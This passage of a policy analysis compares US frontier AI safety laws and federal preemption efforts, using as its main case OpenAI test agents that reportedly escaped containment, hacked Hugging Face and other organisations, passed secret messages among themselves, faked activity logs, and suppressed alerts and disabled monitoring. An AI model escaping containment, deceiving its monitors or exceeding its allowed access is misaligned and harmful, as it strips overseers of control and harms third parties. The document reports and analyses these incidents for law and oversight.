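The remaining category, deception, applies only if the model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to produce that behaviour, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

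Arnold and Llerena were unsure whether the agents had deceived OpenAI. The agents had bypassed restrictions and tried to pass the test with stolen information, but they might just have used every available means to solve the task. Nobody outside the company then knew whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published an investigation that helps answer this. According to Mission Local's account, the agents left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking a log is a fairly plain example of deceiving whoever monitors it.

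Arnold and Llerena read the law's exclusion more narrowly than KQED, which reported that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The statute's wording supports Arnold and Llerena. The exclusion covers a test designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking skill in a controlled environment. In an earlier Anthropic test, in April, a researcher challenged an early version of the company's Mythos model to break out of an isolated system and send a message, which it did. A developer can reasonably say that such a test was designed to produce an escape. OpenAI had asked for hacking, but not for an attack on a real company or for false logs.

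Increased catastrophic risk is the hardest condition to meet. Arnold and Llerena argue that an incident with little financial damage and no injuries falls far short of mass casualties or a billion-dollar loss. They add that greater ability alone can't be the test, because many improvements in a model's abilities raise the possible consequences of its actions. But one could reasonably argue that an unsupervised model that defeats its developer's containment and then breaks into a real company has shown two of the abilities in the law's definition of catastrophic risk, and that the next target could be a hospital. A court might accept that argument, but a company's lawyers could also advise in good faith that it need not report the incident.

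The state agreed that no report was due. Jonathan Snow, deputy director for homeland security at the Office of Emergency Services, told the 10 August hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold". He spoke before METR and Redwood Research published their findings, so he may not have known about the faked logs. In September, a spokesperson for the office still defended the law, telling Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

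That limit is sensible, since few people would want the state's AI office to investigate if criminals tricked an OpenAI employee into revealing a payroll password. But it doesn't answer the criticism. In this case the developer's own models had escaped and attacked another company without being instructed to, which is much closer to what the legislature was worried about when it put "loss of control" in the law.

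Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their systems had also gained unauthorised access to outside organisations, and Reuters tied OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. SB 53 did not cover those incidents either, according to Mission Local. Arnold and Llerena note that New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same definition of a critical safety incident as SB 53, so a developer would face the same question of coverage in all three states.

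### Would SB 1047 have required a report?

Senator Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the attack, "given the multiple state pathways to trigger the bill". The bill's text largely supports him on reporting.

SB 1047 would have required a report even without deception if a model acted on its own, without a user's request, or if important controls failed, and this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. OpenAI might have replied that it had asked the agents to hack, but as KQED put it, "They were not told to leave the building." Either way, the failure of the test environment would have been a separate ground for reporting.

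OpenAI could have disputed the increase in risk, much as it could under SB 53's deception category. SB 1047 would have made the state's task somewhat easier, because critical harm started at $500 million in damage instead of SB 53's $1 billion. The state also would not have had to argue about whether the agents were deceptive or what the test was designed to elicit.

The deadline might also have come sooner under SB 1047, which would have given a developer 72 hours from when it had enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred. SB 53 allows 15 days from when the developer discovers the incident. OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May, according to Mission Local. We don't know whether those early signs amounted to a reportable incident, but under SB 1047 a developer could not have postponed the deadline by failing to draw an obvious conclusion.

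It is more doubtful that SB 1047 would have made the test itself unlawful, because its ban on unreasonably dangerous use exempted reasonable evaluations. The state has since alleged that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, without proper oversight, in an environment the models could exploit. If that is true, the evaluation may not have been reasonable enough for the exemption to apply.

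### What the public learned without a duty to report

OpenAI voluntarily disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, and its account contained more than the brief report SB 53 would have required. Arnold and Llerena list much that officials would still have needed to know, such as how hard the test environment was to escape, how long OpenAI took to detect the breach, and whether earlier incidents should have warned it.

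OpenAI also let METR and Redwood Research investigate, but Mission Local reports that they could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. They agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed or how effectively it had responded. They could therefore describe the agents' actions in detail without settling what the company knew beforehand. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI praised their work but said it hardly dealt with OpenAI's organisational failures.

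A stronger reporting duty would matter most for incidents that companies would otherwise not disclose. In July, KQED asked how often models under development had escaped at companies that chose not to disclose it, and nobody in Sacramento or Washington could answer. An investigation by the attorney general gave California part of the answer in November.

### The attorney general's lawsuit

Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the attack in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena around 1 October. The California Department of Justice, which he heads, said it was also monitoring the industry's compliance with California law. It said it was ready to enforce two new laws, on companion chatbots and chatbot-enabled toys, once they took effect, but it did not mention SB 53.

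On 16 November Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was foreseeable. OpenAI deliberately removes safeguards while it trains and experiments with its models. Bonta says the company assured the public that it kept those sessions under strict control and constant oversight, yet for weeks before the attack it ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped.

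Bonta also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and put growth ahead of safety. He describes further intrusions by its agents, including into foreign government databases that held sensitive health information. According to Bonta, OpenAI disclosed in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). This conduct seems closer to SB 53's deception category than the Hugging Face attack does, although the state would still have to show that it increased catastrophic risk.

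OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That is more than the company had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these are self-reported incidents, not confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been minor, but Bonta says he can't tell because OpenAI answered his subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

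OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the state seemed to be targeting one company for a problem all the major AI developers had found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He said the company had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand the problem and would keep working with Bonta's office. His statement did not dispute the figure of 80.

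### Why the state used older laws

Bonta brought two claims, neither based directly on SB 53. One is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other is for public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. The complaint's caption cites only these two laws, and its opening allegations do not mention SB 53.

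Bonta could still use a violation of SB 53 to support his first claim, because courts can treat a breach of another law as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law. Several of his allegations overlap with SB 53's duties. The statute bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, and bars developers from silencing certain employees. NPR reports that the state accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety.

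In each case, however, the older laws give him more room.

| Issue in the suit | Under SB 53 | Under the older laws |
|---|---|---|
| Testing dangerous models without enough protection | A violation only if the developer's framework promised the protection | Possibly an unfair practice or a public nuisance |
| Misleading assurances about safety | Banned if they concern catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework; good-faith exception | Possibly a fraudulent practice, whatever the risk |
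| Breaking internal policies | A violation only if the policies are part of the framework | Evidence that the company misled people or acted unfairly |
| Civil penalty | Up to $1 million per violation | $2,500 requested from each defendant for each violation |
| Profits from the conduct | No provision | The state asks the court to take them |
| Order to change the conduct | No provision | The state asks for one |

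SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation equals the total for 400 violations at $2,500 each. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two defendants, the $2,500 penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. Courts may count differently, for example by the number of people a statement misled, and the profits at stake could be far larger. But the most useful remedy for public safety is probably a court order, which the legislature left out of SB 53, because it could make OpenAI change how it tests its models.

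Bonta's choice of law suggests that SB 53 is poorly suited to the kind of failure he alleges. His main complaint is that OpenAI ran dangerous tests unsafely, and SB 53 contains no general duty to run them safely. But his choice does not show that OpenAI complied with SB 53. A prosecutor who can prove the same conduct under a law with broader remedies has good reason to use it, and Bonta may have wanted to avoid an argument over whether a particular safety policy belonged to the framework.

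The law also did little to inform Bonta. He learned of the 80 losses of control from OpenAI's answers to his office, after an attack that another company had disclosed. SB 53 lets the state receive reports, but it gives neither Bonta nor the Office of Emergency Services a new power to demand the records behind them. In this case Bonta had to rely on a subpoena, and he says even that produced little. This contrasts with Singer and colleagues' claim that California's approach "empowers government bodies to verify industry claims".

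The nuisance claim could take California further than SB 53 does. According to International Business Times UK, Bonta argues that unsafe testing benefits society too little to justify the danger it creates for companies, public bodies and internet users. A court that accepted this argument would create a safeguard duty and have to decide how much risk a developer may impose on the public. Courts would have faced a similar question under SB 1047, which the legislature passed and Newsom vetoed, because it would have banned unreasonable risk.

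Bonta may not persuade the court. The best-documented attack had one main victim, so he needs the other incidents, or the danger of future ones, to show harm to a considerable number of people. OpenAI can also argue that its tests have great social value. According to KQED, OpenAI switched off the models' safety filters to accurately measure how well they could hack, and a company that stopped running such tests would know less about its own products. Bonta can reply that he objects to the weak containment and poor monitoring, and that OpenAI could have run the same test safely.

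No court has ruled on either claim. A safeguard duty in a statute would have applied to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, but an order against OpenAI would not bind the other two, which have disclosed break-ins by their own systems. Pusateri's complaint that the state has singled out his company therefore has some merit.

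## Are stronger duties following, and could Washington displace the state laws?

Illinois has gone further than California and New York. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, became law in July 2026. It imposes most of the same duties and also requires a yearly check by an outside auditor, a requirement that California's legislature had cut from SB 53. Meanwhile, the Trump administration was trying to stop states from passing such laws, and members of the House of Representatives proposed a federal law to replace them.

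### The Illinois audit

The audit requirement covers frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the preceding year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Each must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the act's detailed rules on auditors' competence and conflicts of interest. Developers must give auditors access to all the materials they need, but auditors must follow the developer's security and confidentiality rules (DLA Piper, 2026).

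Summaries of the act differ on what the audit covers. The law firm Wilson Sonsini writes that it covers compliance with the act's requirements for frameworks, which would let an auditor fault a framework that leaves out a required subject. A fact sheet from Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments, refers to compliance with the developer's framework, which would limit the auditor to checking whether the developer followed that framework.

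The audit isn't a safeguard duty on either reading, because a developer with a weak framework can pass. A framework might require the developer to withhold a model only if the model can guide an untrained person through every step of making a pathogen. The developer could then release a model that can guide that person through all but one step, and still pass the audit.

The audit does help with detection, the weakest part of a self-binding duty. Under SB 53, the state might never learn that a developer had skipped a promised test unless an employee spoke up, whereas an Illinois auditor would ask to see the results. Cooley (2026) accurately describes the change as making companies show that their processes "are actually operating as intended", although the developer still decides what those processes are meant to do.

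SB 315 gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, as New York does, and requires large developers to file disclosure statements from 1 January 2027, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Employees get an anonymous internal channel and can also use the attorney general's Workplace Rights Hotline. Illinois also planned for a federal law. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the state's emergency management agency must designate any federal rules on incident reports, risk mitigation or audits that are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. Developers can then satisfy the Illinois duties by meeting the federal ones.

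Virginia has taken a more tentative step. Under a new law, SB 384, state officials will study the feasibility of a system of independent verification organisations, which are private bodies that check AI developers.

### Auditors and amendments in California

Two California bills, AB 1405 and SB 813, respond to the complaint that too few people were qualified to audit a frontier developer. AB 1405, as Bauer-Kahan introduced it in 2025, would make AI auditors enrol with a state agency and would give the public a way to report auditors' misconduct. Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813, in its original 2025 form, would have the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, but certification would be voluntary for developers. Those versions would help prepare for an audit requirement, but neither would make a developer covered by SB 53 hire an auditor.

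In August 2026, weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. Two years earlier it had opposed SB 1047, arguing that frontier models were a federal matter. The request came late in the legislature's two-year session, which ended on 31 August. Newsom signed an executive order on AI, N-9-26, on 18 September, but a governor's order can only direct state agencies. Widening SB 53's definition of an incident, raising its penalties or adding an audit would require a bill.

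### Washington's attempts to stop the states without a statute

On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast.

Trump then acted alone, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order required the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for funds from a federal broadband grant programme that are not used for building networks. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later.

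The order did not cancel any state law, and could not have. The Constitution's supremacy clause places the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties above state law, but doesn't mention presidential instructions. A president or an agency can displace a state law only by using a power that Congress has granted, usually by issuing a regulation under a statute. Congress has passed no statute on frontier AI safety. Alan Butler, director of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, made this argument four days after the order. He wrote that the president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

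The administration can still discourage legislators, as it did in Utah. HB 286, a bill by the Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, resembled SB 53. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and placed its heaviest duties on developers earning at least $500 million a year, which would have had to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. Fiefia added a right for whistleblowers to sue and a requirement for child protection plans for chatbots that minors could foreseeably reach and that had at least a million monthly users.

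On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the majority leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286 and considered it "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The letter had no legal force, but it shows that the White House objected to more than safeguard duties, since HB 286 was mostly about disclosure. Voters don't seem to have minded the bill enough to reject its sponsor, Fiefia, who beat a sitting state senator in the June Republican primary by 69.5% to 30.5%.

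The Federal Trade Commission then tried a different route. On 1 July 2026, by two votes to none, it invited the public to comment on a draft policy statement that treats state laws such as Colorado's AI Act as "impliedly preempted" wherever they conflict with federal regulation. Implied preemption means that a state law gives way, even though Congress never explicitly said it should, because a company cannot obey both laws or because the state law obstructs Congress's goals.

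EPIC replied that the commission "does not have the authority to preempt state law". That claim may be too broad, since a valid federal regulation can override a conflicting state rule. But a policy statement only explains how an agency reads the law, and a court need not agree. The preemption theory also fits SB 53 poorly, because the commission's main statute bans unfair and deceptive business practices, and a developer can publish a safety framework and report incidents without deceiving anyone.

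Colorado shows how this pressure can work without a court ruling. After Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the state's AI Act, the legislature replaced it with a version based on notices, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May 2026. EPIC said the replacement dropped "many important safety and testing requirements". The original act dealt mainly with discrimination in decisions such as hiring, so the case is only indirect evidence about frontier laws.

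### The constitutional arguments

Without a federal statute, a challenger has to argue that the Constitution itself forbids the state laws. Two arguments have some force.

One argument rests on the dormant commerce clause, the doctrine on interstate trade that also bears on New York's territorial limit. A developer cannot sensibly train one model for California and another for Nevada, so it will follow California's rules everywhere, and one state's legislature will have set national policy. If all fifty states passed such laws with different definitions, the burden could be serious.

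The Supreme Court weakened this argument in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, although nearly all the affected farms were in other states. The Court upheld the ban and refused to strike down a law merely because it changed how companies operated elsewhere. A state still may not favour its own businesses, but SB 53 treats a developer in Texas the same as one in San Francisco. Challengers can also try to show that a law's burden on trade clearly exceeds its local benefits. That would be difficult while the main burdens are writing documents and filing reports, and while California, New York and Illinois use much of the same wording.

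The other argument is that the First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it, and SB 53 makes companies publish their views on catastrophic risk. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court sided with the social media company X against a California law that made platforms report how they defined and handled hate speech, disinformation and similar categories. The court thought the law probably forced companies to express opinions on contested political questions.

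California can answer with *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), in which the Supreme Court allowed states to require businesses to disclose factual, uncontroversial information about what they sell. A model's release date and safety test results look much more like product information than X's views on hate speech did. A developer's judgment about which risks are catastrophic is harder to classify, though it helps California's case that the state doesn't tell the developer what to conclude. Confidential incident reports seem safer from challenge than public frameworks.

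A duty to publish a risk assessment may be more vulnerable to the speech argument than a ban on releasing an unreasonably dangerous model, because the ban regulates conduct. Disclosure is therefore not necessarily the legally cautious choice. A ban would raise other disputes, though, including whether releasing model weights is itself speech.

Neither the task force nor the commission's theory appears to have produced a court ruling by the end of November 2026.

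### Voluntary reviews and a White House accord

In place of the state laws, the Trump administration has mostly offered arrangements that companies can decline. Mollenkamp reported for Roll Call that Trump signed an executive order around the start of June 2026 setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. Developers can give agencies early access to a model, but the order rules out a licensing system that would require permission before release. If an agency finds a serious danger, it can warn the developer, but the developer can still release the model. The order continues the cooperative testing that began under Biden.

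On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee responsible for safety, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", conceding that it isn't legally binding.

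The accord's promise of an outside auditor goes further than the companies' White House commitments of July 2023. But the accord shares their weakness, since each company can withdraw and a regulator could act only against deception.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The first detailed federal alternative was a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on 4 June. It would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), DLA Piper counted the three state frontier laws among those at risk. The consumer group Public Citizen called the draft "a disastrous proposal that Big Tech is celebrating"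 in *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children*. A letter opposing the preemption was signed by 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia.

Obernolte and Trahan spent seven weeks reworking the parts on frontier models and introduced them on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Their four co-sponsors included Scott Peters, one of the House Democrats who had asked Newsom to veto SB 1047. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) sorts developers into three tiers. The money thresholds apply to the previous 36 months, and developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers above it in the table.

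| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model above 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on developing AI | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire a yearly compliance auditor; report on internal-use risk every three months; register |
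| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on developing AI | Hire a licensed verifier to judge whether its safety measures are adequate |

The FRONTIER Act's spending test would cover a laboratory that has spent $3 billion on AI but earned only $100 million, which SB 53's heavier duties would not. Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor, said in a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte that tying coverage to investment spares start-ups. The bill would let a new under secretary of commerce for AI security raise the thresholds but not lower them, so Congress would have to pass another law if better algorithms made smaller models dangerous.

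The bill's definition of a critical safety incident is much wider than California's. Theft of model weights or any loss of control would count, even if nobody was hurt. The attack on Hugging Face would almost certainly have been reportable. The bill also covers the hospital-hacking gang that SB 53 leaves out, because its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model's help in making a "cyber weapon", whether or not people direct the attack. The bill is weaker than SB 53 in other places: it has no whistleblower protections, and it bans only knowing falsehoods in the reports on new models, whereas California bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk wherever a developer makes them.

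Like Illinois, the bill would make large developers pay for a yearly audit of whether they followed their own frameworks. Only very large developers would also have to hire a federally licensed independent verification organisation to assess whether those frameworks were adequate. The verifier would report at least every six months to the under secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not edit or withhold unfavourable findings. The developer would have 14 days to say what it would do about any recommendation, and the verifier would have another seven to say whether that was enough.

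The verifier's standard is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model has a one in a thousand chance of causing a disaster that costs $1 trillion:

0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion

The FRONTIER Act's definition doesn't take into account whether the developer could have prevented the risk, so a very useful model could pass despite considerable avoidable danger. For example, a model expected to bring $20 billion in benefits could pass even if a $10 million safeguard would have removed the whole risk. A court applying SB 1047's standard of reasonable care could have asked why the developer had not bought the safeguard.

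A developer that fell below even this standard would not clearly be breaking the law. The bill lists what can bring a penalty, such as failing to hire a verifier, refusing it access or misrepresenting the response to its advice, but the list doesn't include failing to reach an acceptable level. A developer could apparently reply that it had read the recommendation and disagreed. The under secretary might close this gap by regulation, since the bill calls for rules on when corrective action is mandatory and for minimum requirements for frameworks. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says that frameworks would have to meet those requirements, although the bill's section on frameworks doesn't mention them.

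The bill's clearest safeguard would let the secretary of commerce stop a model. A verifier might find, for example, that a company's new model gives novices real help with a pathogen, that the filters don't work and that people are already using it. If the verifier considered the catastrophic risk imminent, it would have to tell the secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend the model's release, its use inside the company or further training. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and the company could get a hearing at which the secretary would have to justify it. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only after a fresh finding. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilfully breaking one could mean up to ten years in prison.

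SB 1047 would have given California no such power over training. But the federal power depends on one official choosing to use it, and the federal bill would make it the only way for any federal officer, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. If the secretary never issued orders, the government could do less than it might be able to do now. "Imminent catastrophic risk" is also vague. The bill defines it as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk is itself only a foreseeable and material chance of disaster. A secretary could therefore decide that many models pose a present risk, or could wait until a disaster had begun.

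Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, called the FRONTIER Act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", in a statement from Trahan's office carried by Capitol Releases, though he added that it had flaws he wanted fixed. His praise is easy to defend on incident reports and outside verification. But SB 1047's ban on unreasonably dangerous releases was stronger than anything the FRONTIER Act imposes before a danger becomes imminent.

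### The preemption clause

Section 9 of the July bill says that no state may "adopt or enforce" a law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, third-party auditing and incident reporting. The clause would be permanent, with no three-year limit. Trahan's summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the clause's targets.

The word "new" makes the clause less clear than the summary suggests. California could argue that SB 53 is not a new obligation, since it applied before Congress acted. Developers would answer that the word "enforce" makes sense only if the clause covers existing laws. Developers probably have the stronger argument, given what the sponsors have written.

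Timing is a more practical problem, because Section 9 would take effect as soon as the president signed the bill. Large developers would then have a year before they had to publish a federal framework or hire an auditor, and the government would have 180 days to set up a way to report incidents. For some months, companies might have no duty to publish a framework and nowhere to send incident reports.

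Much state law would survive. The bill expressly preserves generally applicable laws, which should include the two that Bonta is using against OpenAI. SB 53's whistleblower rules also fall outside the three areas of disclosure, auditing and incident reports. On its face, the bill would also leave room for a state ban on releasing an unreasonably dangerous model, a duty that states have failed to keep, even as Congress took over the duties they have managed to pass. Developers would surely argue that such a ban conflicted with the federal scheme. They could note that the bill protects state rules on the use of AI only if those rules put no duties on developers over training or release, but that condition limits an exception and doesn't widen the preemption clause.

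### From a ceiling to a floor

On 19 November Trahan released an outline of a revised bill with "floor preemption", under which the federal act would override weaker state laws but leave in place those that protect the public more. A federal deadline of 72 hours for incident reports would presumably replace California's 15-day deadline, while the state's whistleblower protections would remain.

Other comparisons would be harder. SB 53 gives developers longer to report an incident but has a broader ban on misleading statements. If a court compared the laws as a whole, it would have to decide which difference matters more. Comparing them one provision at a time would be easier, but a company might then have to follow the strictest parts of several laws.

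Industry groups object to that result. Matt Schruers, head of the trade group CCIA, told a panel on 1 December that the goal should be one consistent standard for all fifty states, according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. CCIA's chief economist has estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, nearly all of it from extra tax revenue. That figure depends on CCIA's assumptions about how much faster businesses would adopt AI. It also covers state AI laws of every kind, of which legislatures enacted 131 in 2025, so it is weak evidence about three frontier laws that apply to a handful of companies and largely copy one another.

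Butler told the same panel that Congress should find the strongest state protections and match them. If it did, a federal floor and a federal ceiling would differ little at first, but if a new danger appeared, a floor would let states respond without waiting for Congress. Fiefia opposed a freeze on state laws, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI," but he accepted that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

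### Where the bill stands

The FRONTIER Act has not become law, and neither chamber has voted on it. As of early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no action beyond the bill's referral to two House committees on the day it was introduced. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and co-sponsor, wanted a committee to add language on containing models and approve the bill that month. There is no sign that this happened. The July text would have required OpenAI to report its agents' escape, but it set no standard for the test environment they escaped from.

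Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not signed on to her changes, according to a Politico report summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Besides the federal floor, her version would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. She had not released the full text by 29 November.

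The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then expires. Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. That is enough to pass a bill in the House, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a veto by Trump would take two thirds of each chamber. If every Democrat voted to override, supporters would still need roughly 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate.

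States are moving ahead in the meantime. The RAISE Act and the first duties under SB 315 take effect on 1 January, and Fiefia plans to reintroduce his Utah bill in the coming session.

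## Why did transparency duties pass where safeguard duties failed?

Legislatures in California and New York both passed safeguard duties, but their governors stopped them. Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047, and Hochul agreed to sign New York's RAISE Act, passed in June 2025, only if its text was changed. SB 1047 won more votes in the California Assembly than SB 53 did, though it also drew more opposition. It passed 48 to 16, and SB 53 passed 45 to 7.

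An explanation therefore has to account for the decisions of two governors as well as two legislatures. The record best supports a combination of causes, with cost explaining the least. Safeguard duties would have let a court judge a company's decisions, and the companies that objected had more success with governors than with legislators. Limited evidence about safeguards gave Newsom a respectable reason for his veto, and the wish for a common text across states explains much of what Hochul did.

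| Measure | Strictest duty | Legislature | Governor or president |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Report to government | No vote | Biden issued it; Trump revoked it |
| SB 1047 (2024) | Meet a safety standard | Passed | Newsom vetoed it |
| SB 53 (2025) | Follow one's own plan | Passed, after audits were cut | Newsom signed it |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 text | Meet a safety standard | Passed | Hochul signed it on condition that the legislature replace it |
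| RAISE Act, final text (2026) | Follow one's own plan | Passed | Hochul signed it |
| Utah HB 286 (2026) | Mostly disclosure | Died in the Senate | The White House opposed it |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Follow one's own plan, with a yearly audit | Passed | Became law |

The laws that passed do more than require transparency, since California can fine a large developer for breaking its own safety framework. SB 53's official title, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, obscures this. In Hyperdimensional's *The AI Patchwork Emerges* (2026), the policy writer Dean Ball complained that every sponsor now calls a bill a transparency mandate because it "sounds like a lighter touch" than regulation. The question is why companies and governors could accept fines for developers that break their own commitments but not for those that take unreasonable risks.

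### Was disclosure simply cheaper?

If cost to companies decided which bills passed, the successful bills would be those that required only what companies already did. SB 53 fits this pattern. Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill on 8 September 2025, writing that it would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". It named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as companies with similar frameworks.

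But the companies had also promised to test their models and protect the weights. A developer that already did both well would have paid little extra to continue under SB 1047. The bill's audits and detailed records would have cost more, but only for developers that spent over $100 million on computing for a single model. OpenAI told Newsom in 2025 that large firms can absorb compliance costs and that early-stage teams often cannot. That is an argument for exempting start-ups, as both California bills largely did.

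Anthropic also argued that without a mandate, developers could face growing pressure to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener likewise said that SB 53 would "establish a level playing field". This argument is sound, but it supports a safeguard duty at least as well, because a careful company loses more to a rival that skips months of safety work than to one that skips publishing a web page. Yet in the same endorsement, Anthropic praised SB 53 for using disclosure in place of the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts", so something other than expense separated SB 53 from the previous year's bill.

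### Who decides whether a company was careful enough?

A company that writes its own framework knows roughly what the law will require of it, whereas a company held to a standard of reasonable care finds out when a judge rules on what it has already done. If this difference mattered most to companies, they would tolerate a duty to follow their own frameworks and resist a safeguard duty, even when both carried penalties. That is close to what happened. In September 2025, Wiener strengthened SB 53's duty to comply with the framework while cutting much else from the bill.

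On 11 August 2025, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer wrote to Newsom. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) warned of "a liability regime" that could push smaller developers out of California. He mainly asked the state to treat a frontier developer as compliant if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI or had a safety agreement with a US federal agency. OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the code and already had such an agreement, so it could have satisfied California without doing anything new. SB 53 grants much less, allowing a federal standard to replace only its rules on reporting incidents.

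The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, observed in summer 2025 that state bills had shifted toward transparency and away from liability, partly because of the controversy over SB 1047. One of its three main examples was New York's RAISE Act, although that bill still banned unreasonably risky releases and carried fines of up to $30 million. Governor Hochul later completed New York's shift toward transparency.

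Anthropic's phrase about prescriptive mandates fits SB 1047's shutdown requirement and computing cluster rules much better than it fits reasonable care, which leaves the choice of method to the developer. Hochul made nearly the opposite complaint about the RAISE Act, that it lacked specificity. These objections leave legislators little room, because critics can say that a list of required safeguards will soon be out of date and that a duty to do whatever is reasonable is too vague. A disclosure law avoids both complaints because it doesn't define what is safe.

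This explanation has two problems. Newsom did not mention liability in his veto message, and the veto left companies answerable in court. Ordinary negligence law still applies to them, and Attorney General Bonta is now asking a court to treat OpenAI's testing as a public nuisance. The veto still mattered a great deal to companies, because it spared them a statute written for frontier models that would have let the attorney general sue before anyone was hurt.

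### Did lawmakers know which safeguards to require?

Newsom said in 2024 that rules should follow evidence, then commissioned a study. Singer and colleagues describe SB 53 as a way to ease the dilemma of regulating too early or too late. On this view, disclosure comes first because it produces the evidence needed for later rules.

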